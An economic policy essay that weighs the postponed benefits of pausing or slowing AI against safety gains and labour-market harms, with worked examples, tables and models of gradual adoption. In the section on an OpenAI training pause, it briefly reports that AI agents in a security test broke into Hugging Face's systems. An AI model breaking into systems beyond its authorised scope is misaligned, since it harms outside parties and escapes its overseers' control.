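pass-through = delay in benefits ÷ length of the slowdown

How much a slowdown postpones AI's benefits depends on how much later AI reaches a given capability, and on how much later people benefit as a result. Suppose that, because of a 12-month pause, AI that can design drugs arrives eight months late and patients get the drugs four months late. The pass-through, which is the delay in benefits divided by the length of the pause, is then 4/12, or a third. It can exceed 100%, for example if investors leave during a pause and don't come back.

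### Pauses, delayed releases and limits on use

A pause in frontier training stops companies from training models more capable than the best existing ones. The best-known proposal is a 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4 (The Indian Express, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*). Hospitals, laboratories and firms could still find new uses for existing models during such a pause, so it would postpone only the benefits that need a better model.

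A delay in deployment keeps a finished model from the public while its developer studies it. Bostrom recommends such a delay between building AGI and releasing it widely. It postpones everything customers would have done with the model, unless the developer gives some of them, such as medical researchers, early access.

Governments or companies can also restrict particular uses of AI. Häggström (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using each new leading model in research to improve later models. The promise still allows a cancer researcher to use the model during those 14 days, so it postpones only the benefits of later models.

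| Kind of slowdown | Benefits it postpones | Benefits that continue |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in frontier training | Those that need a more capable model | New uses of existing models |
| Delay in deployment | Those the public would get from the finished model | The developer's own research, and work by anyone with early access |
| Limit on a particular use | Those that depend on that use | All others |

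Real rules may not fit these categories neatly. Bostrom warns that badly designed regulation could slow useful applications while doing nothing about the serious dangers. Such a rule would have a high pass-through.

### How much later the AI arrives

A company that delays one training run may fall behind by less than the length of the delay, because its researchers can keep working. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effect with a model of AI progress. If a company delays pretraining, the first stage of training, by six weeks but continues its research, the median estimate is that dangerous capabilities arrive two or three days later, which is about 6% of the six weeks. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates how much later they would arrive.

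Waiting periods can have a larger effect because they apply to every new model. Lifland expects that if a company followed the 14-day rule throughout a period of rapid progress, AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would arrive about four weeks late. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay such AI by three and a half to five months. These are medians from very wide ranges, and the second estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

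Häggström supposes that Anthropic's models would reach the level he fears after six more generations of rapid self-improvement. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to 12 weeks. Lifland's figure of four weeks is much shorter, probably because a company can continue its research with the previous model while it waits.

Progress may also catch up after a pause. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during it, so developers might move faster once they restarted. If they worked at one and a half times the normal speed after a 12-month pause, an AI due 18 months after the pause began would arrive six months late, and one due three years after it began would arrive on time.

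This kind of catch-up is the sudden progress that Bostrom warns about, and people would have less experience with weaker systems before stronger ones arrived. If he is right, the pauses that delay AI's benefits least may also do little for safety compared with other pauses.

The pass-through also depends on who takes part. If one company pauses and a competitor releases an equally good model on schedule, the public loses very little, even though the company loses sales. A national pause would have a higher pass-through, especially if it slowed other countries too. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow China.

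### Why long trials don't absorb a pause

Drug candidates typically take seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. If a pause in AI delays a drug's discovery by a year, patients still get it a full year later, however long the trials are. For example, if AI finds a drug in 2031 instead of 2030 and testing takes seven years either way, patients get the drug in 2038 instead of 2037.

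A one-year pause delays a drug by less than a year if the drug would have had to wait for testing anyway. Amodei expects AI to produce so many candidates that they will "jam or overload" the regulatory system unless governments reform it. If good drugs are already queuing for trials when the pause begins, regulators and hospitals can work through the queue, and patients may not notice the pause for some time. But if the pause comes before AI has found any cures, the first ones will be a full year late.

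The pass-through is also lower if testing becomes faster in the meantime. Amodei wants regulators to prepare to accept computer predictions in place of some animal tests, and to let trials use existing data so that they can recruit fewer patients. Suppose such reforms take effect in 2031 and cut six months from the testing of any drug that enters trials afterward. A drug that AI finds in 2031 instead of 2030 then reaches patients six months late rather than a year late.

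In his earlier forecast of a century of medical progress in five to ten years, Amodei allowed only about a year for testing each drug. At today's pace, most of the drugs that AI discovered during those years would still be in testing when the period ended. A reform that cut two years from the process would bring each drug forward by more than a one-year pause would hold it back. The delay from the pause would still be a loss, since governments could reform drug approval without pausing AI. If the reform also cleared the queue, a larger share of any later pause would turn into a delay for patients.

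### A 12-month pause with three outcomes

Suppose good drug candidates normally wait nine months before testing begins, and a 12-month pause in AI development stops new candidates from appearing. Researchers can start trials from the queue for nine months but have nothing new to start for the last three, so later drugs are three months late. The delay would be six months if the usual wait were six months, and the full 12 if there were no queue.

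The table applies these delays to Bostrom's figure of 62 million deaths a year. The "large benefit" columns assume that AI could prevent nearly all deaths and that the cures would reach everyone. The "smaller benefit" columns assume that AI could prevent half of all deaths and that the cures would reach 80% of the people who need them.

| Delay in cures | Extra deaths, large benefit | Break-even risk reduction | Extra deaths, smaller benefit | Break-even risk reduction |
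|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 15.5 million | 0.19 points | 6 million | 0.08 points |
| 6 months | 31 million | 0.38 points | 12 million | 0.15 points |
| 12 months | 62 million | 0.75 points | 25 million | 0.30 points |

Safety researchers get the same 12 months in every row. If AI could prevent nearly all deaths, someone who expects that research to lower the risk of extinction by half a percentage point should reject a pause that delays the cures by 12 months but support one that delays them by only six.

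The example counts only deaths among people now alive and assumes that the pause stops drug discovery completely. If the pause covered only frontier training, researchers could keep looking for drugs with existing models, and the delay would be shorter.

### Writing more code without shipping much more software

Software shows how slowly better AI can turn into benefits for users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who had started using AI tools with similar developers from the same week a year earlier.

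Developers who used every kind of AI coding tool, including agents that work on their own, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They saved changes to their code 180% more often and worked on 50% more projects, but released only 30% more software. The number of new apps rose in most of the four app marketplaces in the study, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise.

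Demirer and colleagues attribute the small rise in releases to the work that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing it for release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and this human work, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for the whole economy. Usage may have stayed flat because the extra apps are poor, or because users need more time to find them. The study leaves out most of the software that companies write for themselves.

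These results suggest that better coding models may bring smaller benefits than their abilities imply. But if each new model would raise releases by a few per cent, delaying it by a year can still postpone that whole gain by a year. A delay postpones less of the benefit if firms use the time to reorganize their reviewing and testing, because they could then make better use of the next model as soon as it arrived. It postpones more if the next model would have done the reviewing itself, because reviewing then remains a bottleneck for longer.

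### When the delay outlasts the pause

A pause could delay benefits for longer than it lasts if researchers move to other work or regulators keep progress slow afterwards. If AI progressed at half speed for two years after a 12-month pause, the benefits would arrive two years late, a pass-through of 200%. Bostrom adds that a pause might cause a recession and make people more pessimistic about the future.

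Some people who fear a pause worry mainly that it would never end. Bostrom compares society to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait a little longer. He thinks governments could repeatedly postpone AI in the same way. This could happen even if nobody was inconsistent, because each generation of leaders might be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades.

Even a small chance that a pause lasts much longer than planned adds a lot to the expected delay. If a one-year pause has a 5% chance of lasting 20 years, the average delay is almost two years. The chance is probably lowest for a pause by a single leading company, because that pause would end when a competitor caught up.

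### OpenAI's two-week pause

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped some of its training for two weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives two reasons. During an OpenAI security test, AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

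The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which models improve by trial and error, for the latest models OpenAI planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI had also stopped work in which its leading models could run code or use the internet, and restarted it case by case under tighter security. Customers could still use its existing models.

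OpenAI acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research. Its executives did not estimate how long the delays would be, according to 杨's Chinese report *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*. Some of the slowdown will continue because the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers, so OpenAI can do about a sixth less of that work with the same chips.

If the pause had delayed every benefit of advanced AI by two weeks, and AI could prevent nearly all deaths, about 2.4 million more people would die. The true effect is probably far smaller, because OpenAI's competitors didn't stop, research continued in other parts of the company, and a limited group of users got Astra in early September. The episode also shows that a company can pause and restart within weeks, but it is weak evidence of whether a government would lift a ban.

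### Amodei's "extra year or two"

The following month, Amodei (2026) called for a longer slowdown across the whole industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Companies would keep training models under his proposal, but they would take longer to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would check their work.

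Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had then. He thinks they can learn a great deal from current models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would use a slowdown partly to study how models work internally and to test them more thoroughly.

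Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If AI could prevent nearly all deaths and a slowdown delayed the cures by two years, the slowdown would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 1.5 percentage points to save as many lives, in expectation, as the delay lost. Halving a 10% risk would be more than enough, but a 2% risk would have to fall by three-quarters. Amodei doesn't say how much he thinks a slowdown would reduce the risk.

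Less capable models would keep improving during his slowdown, so many benefits might not be late at all. But an AI that could do a century's worth of biology in a decade would almost certainly be above the level he calls critical, so people would wait the full year or two for the largest medical benefits.

The measures Amodei has proposed so far would probably cause a much shorter delay. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and suggests speed limits instead, including a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. If cures slipped by the three and a half to five months that Lifland estimates, the delay would have to reduce risk by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points to break even, even if AI could prevent nearly all deaths. Lifland doubts that such a short delay would make AI safe. He thinks that would take many years, and probably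 an agreement with China.

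## What a fast transition costs workers and institutions

Delaying AI would postpone job losses as well as cures. The postponed job losses would still happen, so the jobs AI might take do not all count as a benefit of delay. Suppose a translator will lose her job when a certain model comes out. If the model comes out a year late, she keeps her salary for another year, but her customers go without cheap translation for that year, a loss already included in the cost of delay. She gains more than the year's salary only if the extra time makes losing the job less damaging, for example because she retires or learns another trade first.

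### Why speed matters

Occupations can shrink without layoffs if they shrink slowly. Suppose careers last 40 years and workers are spread evenly across ages, so that 2.5% retire each year. If AI removes half the jobs in an occupation over 20 years, retirements can cover the whole cut if nobody new joins. If it removes half the jobs in five years, retirements cover only 12.5% of the original workforce. Another 37.5% have to leave before they planned to, with skills that have lost much of their value.

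In a fast transition, many displaced workers would also be looking for work at the same time. A bookkeeper who loses her job can apply to other firms, but she will have a harder time if thousands of other bookkeepers are competing for the same openings. If they live in the same town, its shops and restaurants lose customers and may cut jobs too. New kinds of work may eventually replace the old, but the losses may come first, as the subtitle of *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) suggests with the phrase "Why Job Losses Show Up Before Job Creation". The faster jobs disappear, the more people lose theirs before new ones are created.

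A pause helps people adapt only if they use the time to prepare. If firms keep hiring and students keep training for jobs that are about to disappear, the same disruption happens a year later. It could even be more abrupt if AI developers catch up quickly after the pause.

### What job loss does to earnings

Economists study the effects of job loss through mass layoffs, because a firm that closes a plant dismisses good and bad workers alike. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan combined Pennsylvania workers' earnings histories with records of their employers. Long-serving workers who left struggling firms lost an average of 25% of their annual earnings in the long term, and their pay began to fall before they left. The losses depended little on age or sex, and more on the local job market and the worker's former industry. Even workers who got new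 jobs at similar firms had large losses.

A later study of the Great Recession, *Sources of displaced workers' long-term earnings losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2020), helps explain why. It finds that hourly wages drop after a job loss and recover slowly, if at all. Only 11% of the average loss comes from leaving an employer that paid unusually well. The main causes seem to be losing skills that were useful in a particular job, or losing a job that suited the worker especially well.

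AI could make this problem worse by reducing demand for a skill everywhere at once, whereas when one steel mill closes, another may still need its workers' skills. But Pennsylvania's workers lost their jobs in a weak economy with shrinking heavy industry. If AI made the economy grow at 5% a year, people whose work AI couldn't do might find new jobs more easily. If AI could do every job, retraining would be pointless, and people would instead need time to arrange another source of income.

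### What job loss does to health

Losing a job can also shorten a person's life. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) matched the employment records of Pennsylvanian workers in the 1970s and 1980s to deaths between 1980 and 2006. Among long-serving men, death rates were 50% to 100% higher than expected in the year after they lost their jobs, which would raise a normal annual risk of 0.5% to between 0.75% and 1%. The effect then fell sharply, but death rates were still 10% to 15% higher 20 years later.

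*Mortality, Mass-Layoffs, and Career Outcomes*, an earlier version of the study, estimates that someone who loses his job at 40 would lose about 1.5 years of life if the higher death rate lasted. Sullivan and von Wachter also report that mortality tended to rise more among people whose earnings fell more. This suggests that a transition with smaller pay cuts would lead to fewer deaths, though it doesn't prove that the lost pay caused the deaths.

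The effect also appears outside Pennsylvania. *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality* (2015) uses Dutch records of older men with steady careers. Losing a job because a firm suddenly closed raised their chance of dying within five years by 0.6 percentage points, partly through stress. The estimate accounts for the possibility that failing firms already had less healthy workers.

Both studies cover men with long or steady careers, who may have had more to lose than most people. Younger workers and people who change jobs often would probably suffer less. But the studies leave out other harms of job loss, which according to Ann Huff Stevens, an economist at the University of California, Davis, include divorce and worse health and schooling for workers' children.

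### Towns that lost their factories

The best-known evidence on whole communities comes from the growth of Chinese imports, which economists call the China shock. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson divided the United States into 722 local labour markets and compared those whose industries faced a lot of new Chinese competition with those that faced little. American imports might have grown for other reasons, such as changes in what Americans wanted to buy, so they used China's sales to other rich countries to isolate the effect of rising Chinese productivity.

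*The China Syndrome* (2013) attributes about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese imports. The places most exposed to this competition also had higher unemployment, lower wages and more people who had stopped looking for work. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), by the same economists, follows these places to 2019. Chinese competition had stopped growing around 2010, but employment and incomes there were still lower nine years later.

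This method compares places with one another, so it can't measure benefits that reached the whole country, such as cheaper goods. AI may also affect different places. Many of the jobs most exposed to it are in large cities, where other work is easier to find than in small towns, where a factory was often the main employer.

The China shock was spread over more than a decade, and that was still too fast for many places to adjust. One extra year would probably not have helped them much. The shock is evidence that disruption can do lasting harm, but it gives little reason to think that a short delay would prevent that harm.

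### Taxes, benefits and laws

Governments could soften the transition, but their systems depend on most people working and most spells of unemployment being short. Most American states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks, while the earnings losses in Pennsylvania lasted for years. Payroll taxes bring in about a third of federal revenue. If AI moved income from wages to profits, that revenue would fall just as more people needed help. Congress could raise taxes on profits, but its members would first have to agree on how.

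A sudden surge in unemployment claims can strain the benefits system, as it did in the United States during the pandemic. In the spring of 2020, new claims rose from under 300,000 a week to more than six million within a month. Congress added a flat $600 a week to everyone's benefits, partly because many states' old computer systems could not calculate a share of each person's former wage. Some people received more than their former wages, and others waited months for any payment.

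The pandemic also showed that governments can act quickly in an emergency, since Congress approved the extra money within weeks. But they may be less likely to act on job losses that are only forecast, so a year's delay before AI has displaced many people could pass without any reform. A slower spread of AI would instead give governments time to respond to problems as they appeared.

### AI and jobs so far

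AI has not yet caused widespread job losses, but it may be making it harder for young people to start some careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap.

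Firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they already employed. Total employment in the age group fell by only about 2%, so many of those who weren't hired seem to have found work in occupations less exposed to AI. This does less harm than mass layoffs, though some people will have missed the careers they trained for. *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, reports a similar pattern in government records. Employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the most exposed combinations of industry and state over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them.

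Remote work may explain some or all of the fall in junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, analyse 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The jobs most exposed to AI are largely those that people can do from home, where new recruits are harder to supervise and teach. When Lambert and Schindler test the two explanations separately, high exposure to AI or remote work predicts a fall of around five percentage points in the share of new hires who are junior. When they test them together, the effect of remote work remains, while the effect of AI shrinks sharply and often can't be distinguished from zero.

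The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB, in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out, which also raises doubts about whether AI caused the decline. But remote work and AI may be connected causes. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* suggests that remote work split junior jobs into routine tasks that software could then take over.

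Brynjolfsson and his co-authors find a gap of about 18 percentage points in young people's employment growth between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI. They don't claim to have shown that AI caused it. The gap falls to 15 points when they allow for remote work and to 9 when they allow for the share of graduates in each occupation. When they allow for education, remote work and interest rates together, it falls to 8 and is not statistically significant. If AI mainly replaces work that graduates do, allowing for education could hide part of its real effect.

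The fall in hiring has not produced a jump in graduate unemployment. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a national household survey to compare the summer of 2026 with earlier summers. They found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not looking for one made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but there was still no significant increase. These findings are compatible with the 19% gap, because a graduate who takes a job in a less exposed occupation is not unemployed.

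*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms, who expected AI to reduce hiring over the next two years, especially of beginners. Among firms whose revenue was falling and which expected it to fall further, 42% expected to hire fewer beginners because of AI, compared with 28.5% of firms with more mixed results. If firms make these cuts mainly when business is bad, beginners will lose opportunities when other jobs are also scarce. The managers were less willing to use AI in place of a beginner when the work needed judgement, but beginners often acquire that judgement by doing the simpler tasks first.

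None of this evidence comes from a fast transition. Hiring has slowed over several years, and most people have had time to look for other work. If AI became able to do most intellectual work within a year or two, firms might dismiss experienced staff too.

### Who could adapt

People with savings, transferable skills and other employers nearby can cope better with losing a job. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes a 2026 study in which Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre examine which groups and places could adapt to job losses from AI. They find that about 26 million of the 37 million Americans in the most exposed quarter of jobs work in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. About six million, many of them clerical workers, are in highly exposed occupations with low capacity to adapt.

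Lawyers and programmers are therefore likely to cope better than factory workers did, as long as AI affects only some professions. An accountant's transferable skills won't help her if AI has also taken over the jobs she would move to. Training and financial support could help the six million with few options more than a general delay, which would also postpone the benefits for everyone else.

### What a year's delay might save

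A rough calculation can show how much adaptation time is worth compared with the benefits that a delay postpones. It needs an estimate of how many jobs AI will eliminate. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could eventually displace 6% to 7% of American workers, though it expects the effect to be temporary, according to Jacobs, in *New research from Yale says that AI has not yet disrupted US employment*. That would be about 11 million people. The other inputs are assumptions:

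- The 11 million jobs are half of all jobs in the affected occupations, and AI eliminates them over five years.
- Each year 2.5% of the original workers retire, and nobody replaces them. Firms lay off everyone else whose job disappears.
- Each laid-off worker loses 25% of a $60,000 salary for 20 years, or $300,000 in total, and 1.5 years of life.

| When AI eliminates the jobs | Workers laid off | Earnings lost | Years of life lost |
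|---|---|---|---|
| Over five years, starting now | 8.25 million | $2.5 trillion | 12.4 million |
| Over five years, starting a year late, with no new recruits in the meantime | 7.7 million | $2.3 trillion | 11.6 million |
| Over ten years, starting now | 5.5 million | $1.7 trillion | 8.3 million |

The fast transition puts about as many people out of work as the Great Recession, when, according to Stevens, more than eight million Americans lost their jobs. A year's delay prevents only 550,000 of the layoffs, which saves about $165 billion in earnings and 800,000 years of life. It prevents no layoffs if firms keep recruiting as usual during that year.

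The postponed benefits are likely to be much larger. If AI would raise growth from 2% to 5%, a year's delay would cost Americans about $1 trillion a year, or $20 trillion over the same 20 years. The earnings saved would offset less than 1% of that. Under log utility, a 25% loss of income is about nine times as bad as a 3% loss, but this raises the offset only to about 1.5%.

The comparison is similar for health. American life expectancy by 2100 differs by ten years between the Forecasting Research Institute panel's two scenarios. If AI would account for that difference, a year's delay would shorten each person's life by up to seven weeks. For 340 million people, that is about 46 million years of life, more than 50 times what the delay would save by preventing layoffs.

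Delay looks much better if AI displaces many workers but adds little to output. A one-off gain of 0.7%, like Acemoglu's estimate, is worth about $230 billion a year to the United States, and preventing 550,000 layoffs would offset about 70% of the cost of postponing it. But an AI that weak would probably displace far fewer than 11 million people.

Slowing the rollout prevents more layoffs than starting it later. Spreading the change over ten years instead of five saves $825 billion in earnings, or about $1.5 trillion if jobs are also easier to find and the average pay cut is 15% instead of 25%. But it also delays the average benefit by two and a half years, which costs more than a one-year delay.

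These figures leave out damage to local economies, the young people firms never hire, and any political turmoil. To match $20 trillion, a year's delay would have to prevent omitted harms worth more than 100 times the earnings it saved. The calculation may also count some losses twice, because a forecast of total output should already include the lower earnings of people who lose their jobs.

On these assumptions, replacing all the earnings lost in the five-year transition would cost $2.5 trillion, about an eighth of what a year's delay would cost. But governments would have to actually pay this compensation. After the China shock, government benefits rose in the places that lost factories, but they replaced only a small part of the lost income.

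## When gradual adoption beats fast adoption

If a government can't compensate people who lose their jobs to AI, it may still be able to protect them by making firms adopt AI more slowly. Several economists have calculated how much slower adoption should be. Most of their models are about workers who need time to find other jobs, and one is about harms that people discover only after a technology has spread. In all of these models, the technology keeps improving while firms hold back from using it, whereas a pause in AI development would stop that improvement.

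### Why gradual change hurts workers less

*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) models an economy in which machines become able to do some people's jobs. Pay in those jobs can't stay above the cost of the machines, so it falls as the machines get cheaper. Each year a fixed share of the affected workers move to other jobs, where pay is rising, and in the long run everyone is better off.

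How much workers lose during the transition depends on how many are still in the affected jobs when pay is lowest. In the model of routine work, such as clerical and factory jobs, about 2.7% of affected workers change jobs each year and another 2% retire. Suppose machines eventually cut pay in these jobs by 30%. All the workers take the full cut if it happens overnight, but if it takes 20 years, about three-fifths will have changed jobs or retired before pay reaches its lowest point, and the rest will have had time to save.

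A temporary tax on the machines can make a fast change more gradual. Once firms have adopted the machines,

pay in an affected job = (1 + tax rate) × cost of the machine

Suppose a machine can do a woman's job for 95% of her wage. A 10% tax on the machine raises its cost to 104.5% of her wage, so her employer keeps her on at full pay. When the machine's cost before tax falls to 80% of her old wage, the tax keeps her pay at 88% of it.

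Lehr and Restrepo's formula for the best tax adds up the following product across all jobs:

(B ÷ M) × (V − 1) × E

B is the total pay of people in the job, and M is spending on the machines. V is the value of an extra dollar to those people, relative to its value to the average person. E is the percentage by which their pay falls when firms use 1% more machines. The tax should therefore be high when the machines greatly reduce pay, affected workers have had to cut their spending sharply, and few have managed to leave. It should fall to zero as they leave, because propping up pay in those jobs then helps hardly anyone.

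The table gives Lehr and Restrepo's estimates for the United States. The ranges depend on how well workers can save, borrow and share risks.

| | Automation of routine jobs, from 1986 | Chinese imports, from 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of workers in affected jobs | 28% | 1.6% |
| Affected workers' loss without a tax | 1–3% | 9.5–12% |
| Best tax at first | 7–16% | 6–15% |
| Affected workers' gain from the tax | 2–4 points | 1–3 points |
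| Other workers' loss from the tax | 1–2 points | 0.01–0.05 points |

Gains and losses are measured in lifetime consumption. In the automation example, more than twice as many people lose from the tax as gain from it. Total output also falls, so the case for the tax depends on valuing a dollar more when it goes to people whose pay has dropped.

When workers can save, the best tax stops adoption completely for the first four or five years. The delay costs little, because the earliest machines are only slightly cheaper than the workers they would replace. AI, however, might be much cheaper than workers from the start. If it could do a job for a tenth of a worker's pay, a 10% tax would raise its cost only to 11% of her pay, and firms would still adopt it at once.

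### Workers who can't borrow

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) argues that slowing automation can also make the economy more efficient. A worker who loses her job to a machine can expect to earn more once she finds other work. She would like to borrow against that income, but banks may not lend to her, so she might be willing to give up $2 in ten years for $1 today. Firms compare present and future profits at the market interest rate, so they automate too early, when lost wages hurt her most. This argument for a tax on automation holds even if the government doesn't care about inequality.

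In Beraja and Zorzi's model of American automation since 1980, the best tax on automation starts at about 5%, rises to about 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. With this tax, half of the automation takes 22 years instead of 16. Workers in the automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% of consumption, other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%. The overall gain is 0.20%. The model reproduces how quickly the pay gap between the two groups of workers widened. If the gap widens faster, the gain from slowing automation is larger.

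In *Should Robots be Taxed?*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017) focus on workers who chose their occupation before robots became cheap and can no longer retrain. In a VoxEU article, they put the best tax on robots at 7% in the first decade, 3% in the second and 1% in the third, falling to zero once those workers have retired. A permanent tax would give young people, who can still choose other work, less reason to do so.

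The tax on robots makes up for a weakness of income tax. A government that wants to help low-paid routine workers can't easily distinguish them from engineers who choose to work few hours. If it is too generous to people with low incomes, some engineers will cut their hours to qualify. A tax on robots narrows the pay gap between the two groups, so fewer engineers are tempted to do this and the government can redistribute more.

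### When everyone needs retraining at once

In most of these models, a worker's chance of finding a new job doesn't depend on how many others are looking. *Too Fast to Adjust*, a 2026 working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, instead assumes that retraining has limited capacity. Suppose AI displaces ten million people and training programmes can take one million a year. If the job losses are spread over ten years, everyone gets a place at once. If they happen over five years, five million people are waiting by the end, and the last of them wait five years. In the paper's model, some people become discouraged while they wait and leave the labour force for good, so the faster pace does permanent damage even though AI eventually displaces the same number of people in both cases. Doubling the number of training places would remove the queue without slowing AI.

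Firms might also automate too quickly because each one ignores the effect on its rivals' sales. Laid-off workers spend less, and *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) points out that their former employer bears only part of the lost sales. If ten equal firms share a market, each loses a tenth of the sales that its own layoffs destroy, and its rivals lose the rest. The paper proposes taxing each firm for the losses its layoffs impose on rivals.

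*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) argues that this kind of fall in spending could cause a recession if AI improves quickly, institutions adapt slowly and governments redistribute too little. Its depth and length would depend on how fast governments respond. The paper does not forecast that these three conditions will occur.

### Waiting to learn about harms

Waiting can also show whether a technology is dangerous. Suppose a country is considering AI tutors for its schools. If the tutors work, their benefits will total 100, including 5 in the first year. There is a 20% chance that they will harm children's learning instead. The damage would be 150 if schools became too dependent on them to stop, but 8 if schools could drop them after a year.

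| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Adopt now, with no way back | 50 |
| Wait a year and find out whether they are harmful | 76 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then adopt with no way back | 46 |
| Adopt now, find out within a year, and drop them if they are harmful | 78.4 |

Adopting now is better than never adopting, but waiting is better still if the country will learn the answer in the meantime and couldn't undo its choice. The difference of 26 between waiting and adopting now is the option value of waiting. If the country would learn nothing by waiting, or schools could easily reverse the choice, it is better to start now.

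In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, each sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. They assume a 20% chance that the technology has seriously harmful uses, twice the median estimate of extinction risk in a survey of AI experts. If it does, the harm appears after 20 years on average, and half the sectors using the technology by then can't go back. The 20% chance falls with each year that passes without a disaster, to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40.

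A sector should switch when

this year's gain > chance of a disaster this year × chance of being unable to go back × loss if that happens

The chance of a disaster starts at 1% a year and falls. Sectors where misuse would do the least damage should adopt the technology first, and more should follow as people become confident that it is safe.

### Why faster growth can justify slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more powerful technology does more damage when people misuse it. Better language models, for example, can write more convincing disinformation. If a sector can't go back after a disaster, the damage there grows as fast as the technology improves. The discounted total of a yearly loss that starts at 1 and grows forever is

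1 ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

At a 4% discount rate, this comes to about 71 if the technology improves by 2.6% a year and 500 if it improves by 3.8%. Faster growth therefore makes being stuck with a harmful technology seven times as damaging. It also makes a safe technology more valuable, but most of that value lies far in the future, and sectors that wait a few years will still receive it.

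Solving the model with these two growth rates gives the following dates:

| | Technology improves by 2.6% a year | Technology improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| First sectors switch | Year 18 | Year 9 |
| Half have switched | Year 35 | Year 48 |
| All have switched | Year 43 | Year 59 |

Sectors start using the faster-improving technology sooner, because it overtakes the old one sooner, but it takes longer to reach every sector. Part of the initial wait comes from the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one. If it started out 50% better, the first sectors would switch at once. The last sectors would switch after about 29 years with the slower-improving technology and 56 with the faster-improving one.

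The result depends on very large damages. In the example, harmful uses do damage equal to between one and five times a sector's output. If the damage were less than the output, faster growth should speed up adoption, because even a harmful version of the technology would eventually be worth using. Acemoglu and Lensman also need the discount rate to be higher than the growth rate, since the totals are otherwise infinite. With their 4% discount rate, the model can't be used for an AI that raises growth to 5% or more.

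They also assume that people learn about the dangers equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people discover harms mainly through use, they learn less by waiting, and it may be better to start early on a small scale. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models this choice for a single firm, which can adopt AI fully, wait, or pay for a limited trial to learn how to use AI without committing to go further. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that governments might similarly try the technology in a few sectors first.

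Without regulation, firms adopt too soon because they bear only part of the harm. They may also adopt in the wrong order. For example, a social media company that could profit from disinformation would be among the first to use AI to produce it, even though it could be disastrous for democracy. A single tax rate for all sectors would delay everyone without changing this order. Acemoglu and Lensman instead propose banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until people know more about the risks, while letting other sectors use it freely. Regulators would need to know roughly which sectors are dangerous, but not exactly how dangerous each one is.

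### Compensation instead of delay

The main objection to slowing adoption for the sake of workers is that a government could pay them instead, without giving up any of the gains from the technology. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, the best tax on machines is zero if the government can send money directly to the affected workers. Guerreiro and colleagues likewise find no reason to tax robots if the government can tax routine workers and engineers separately.

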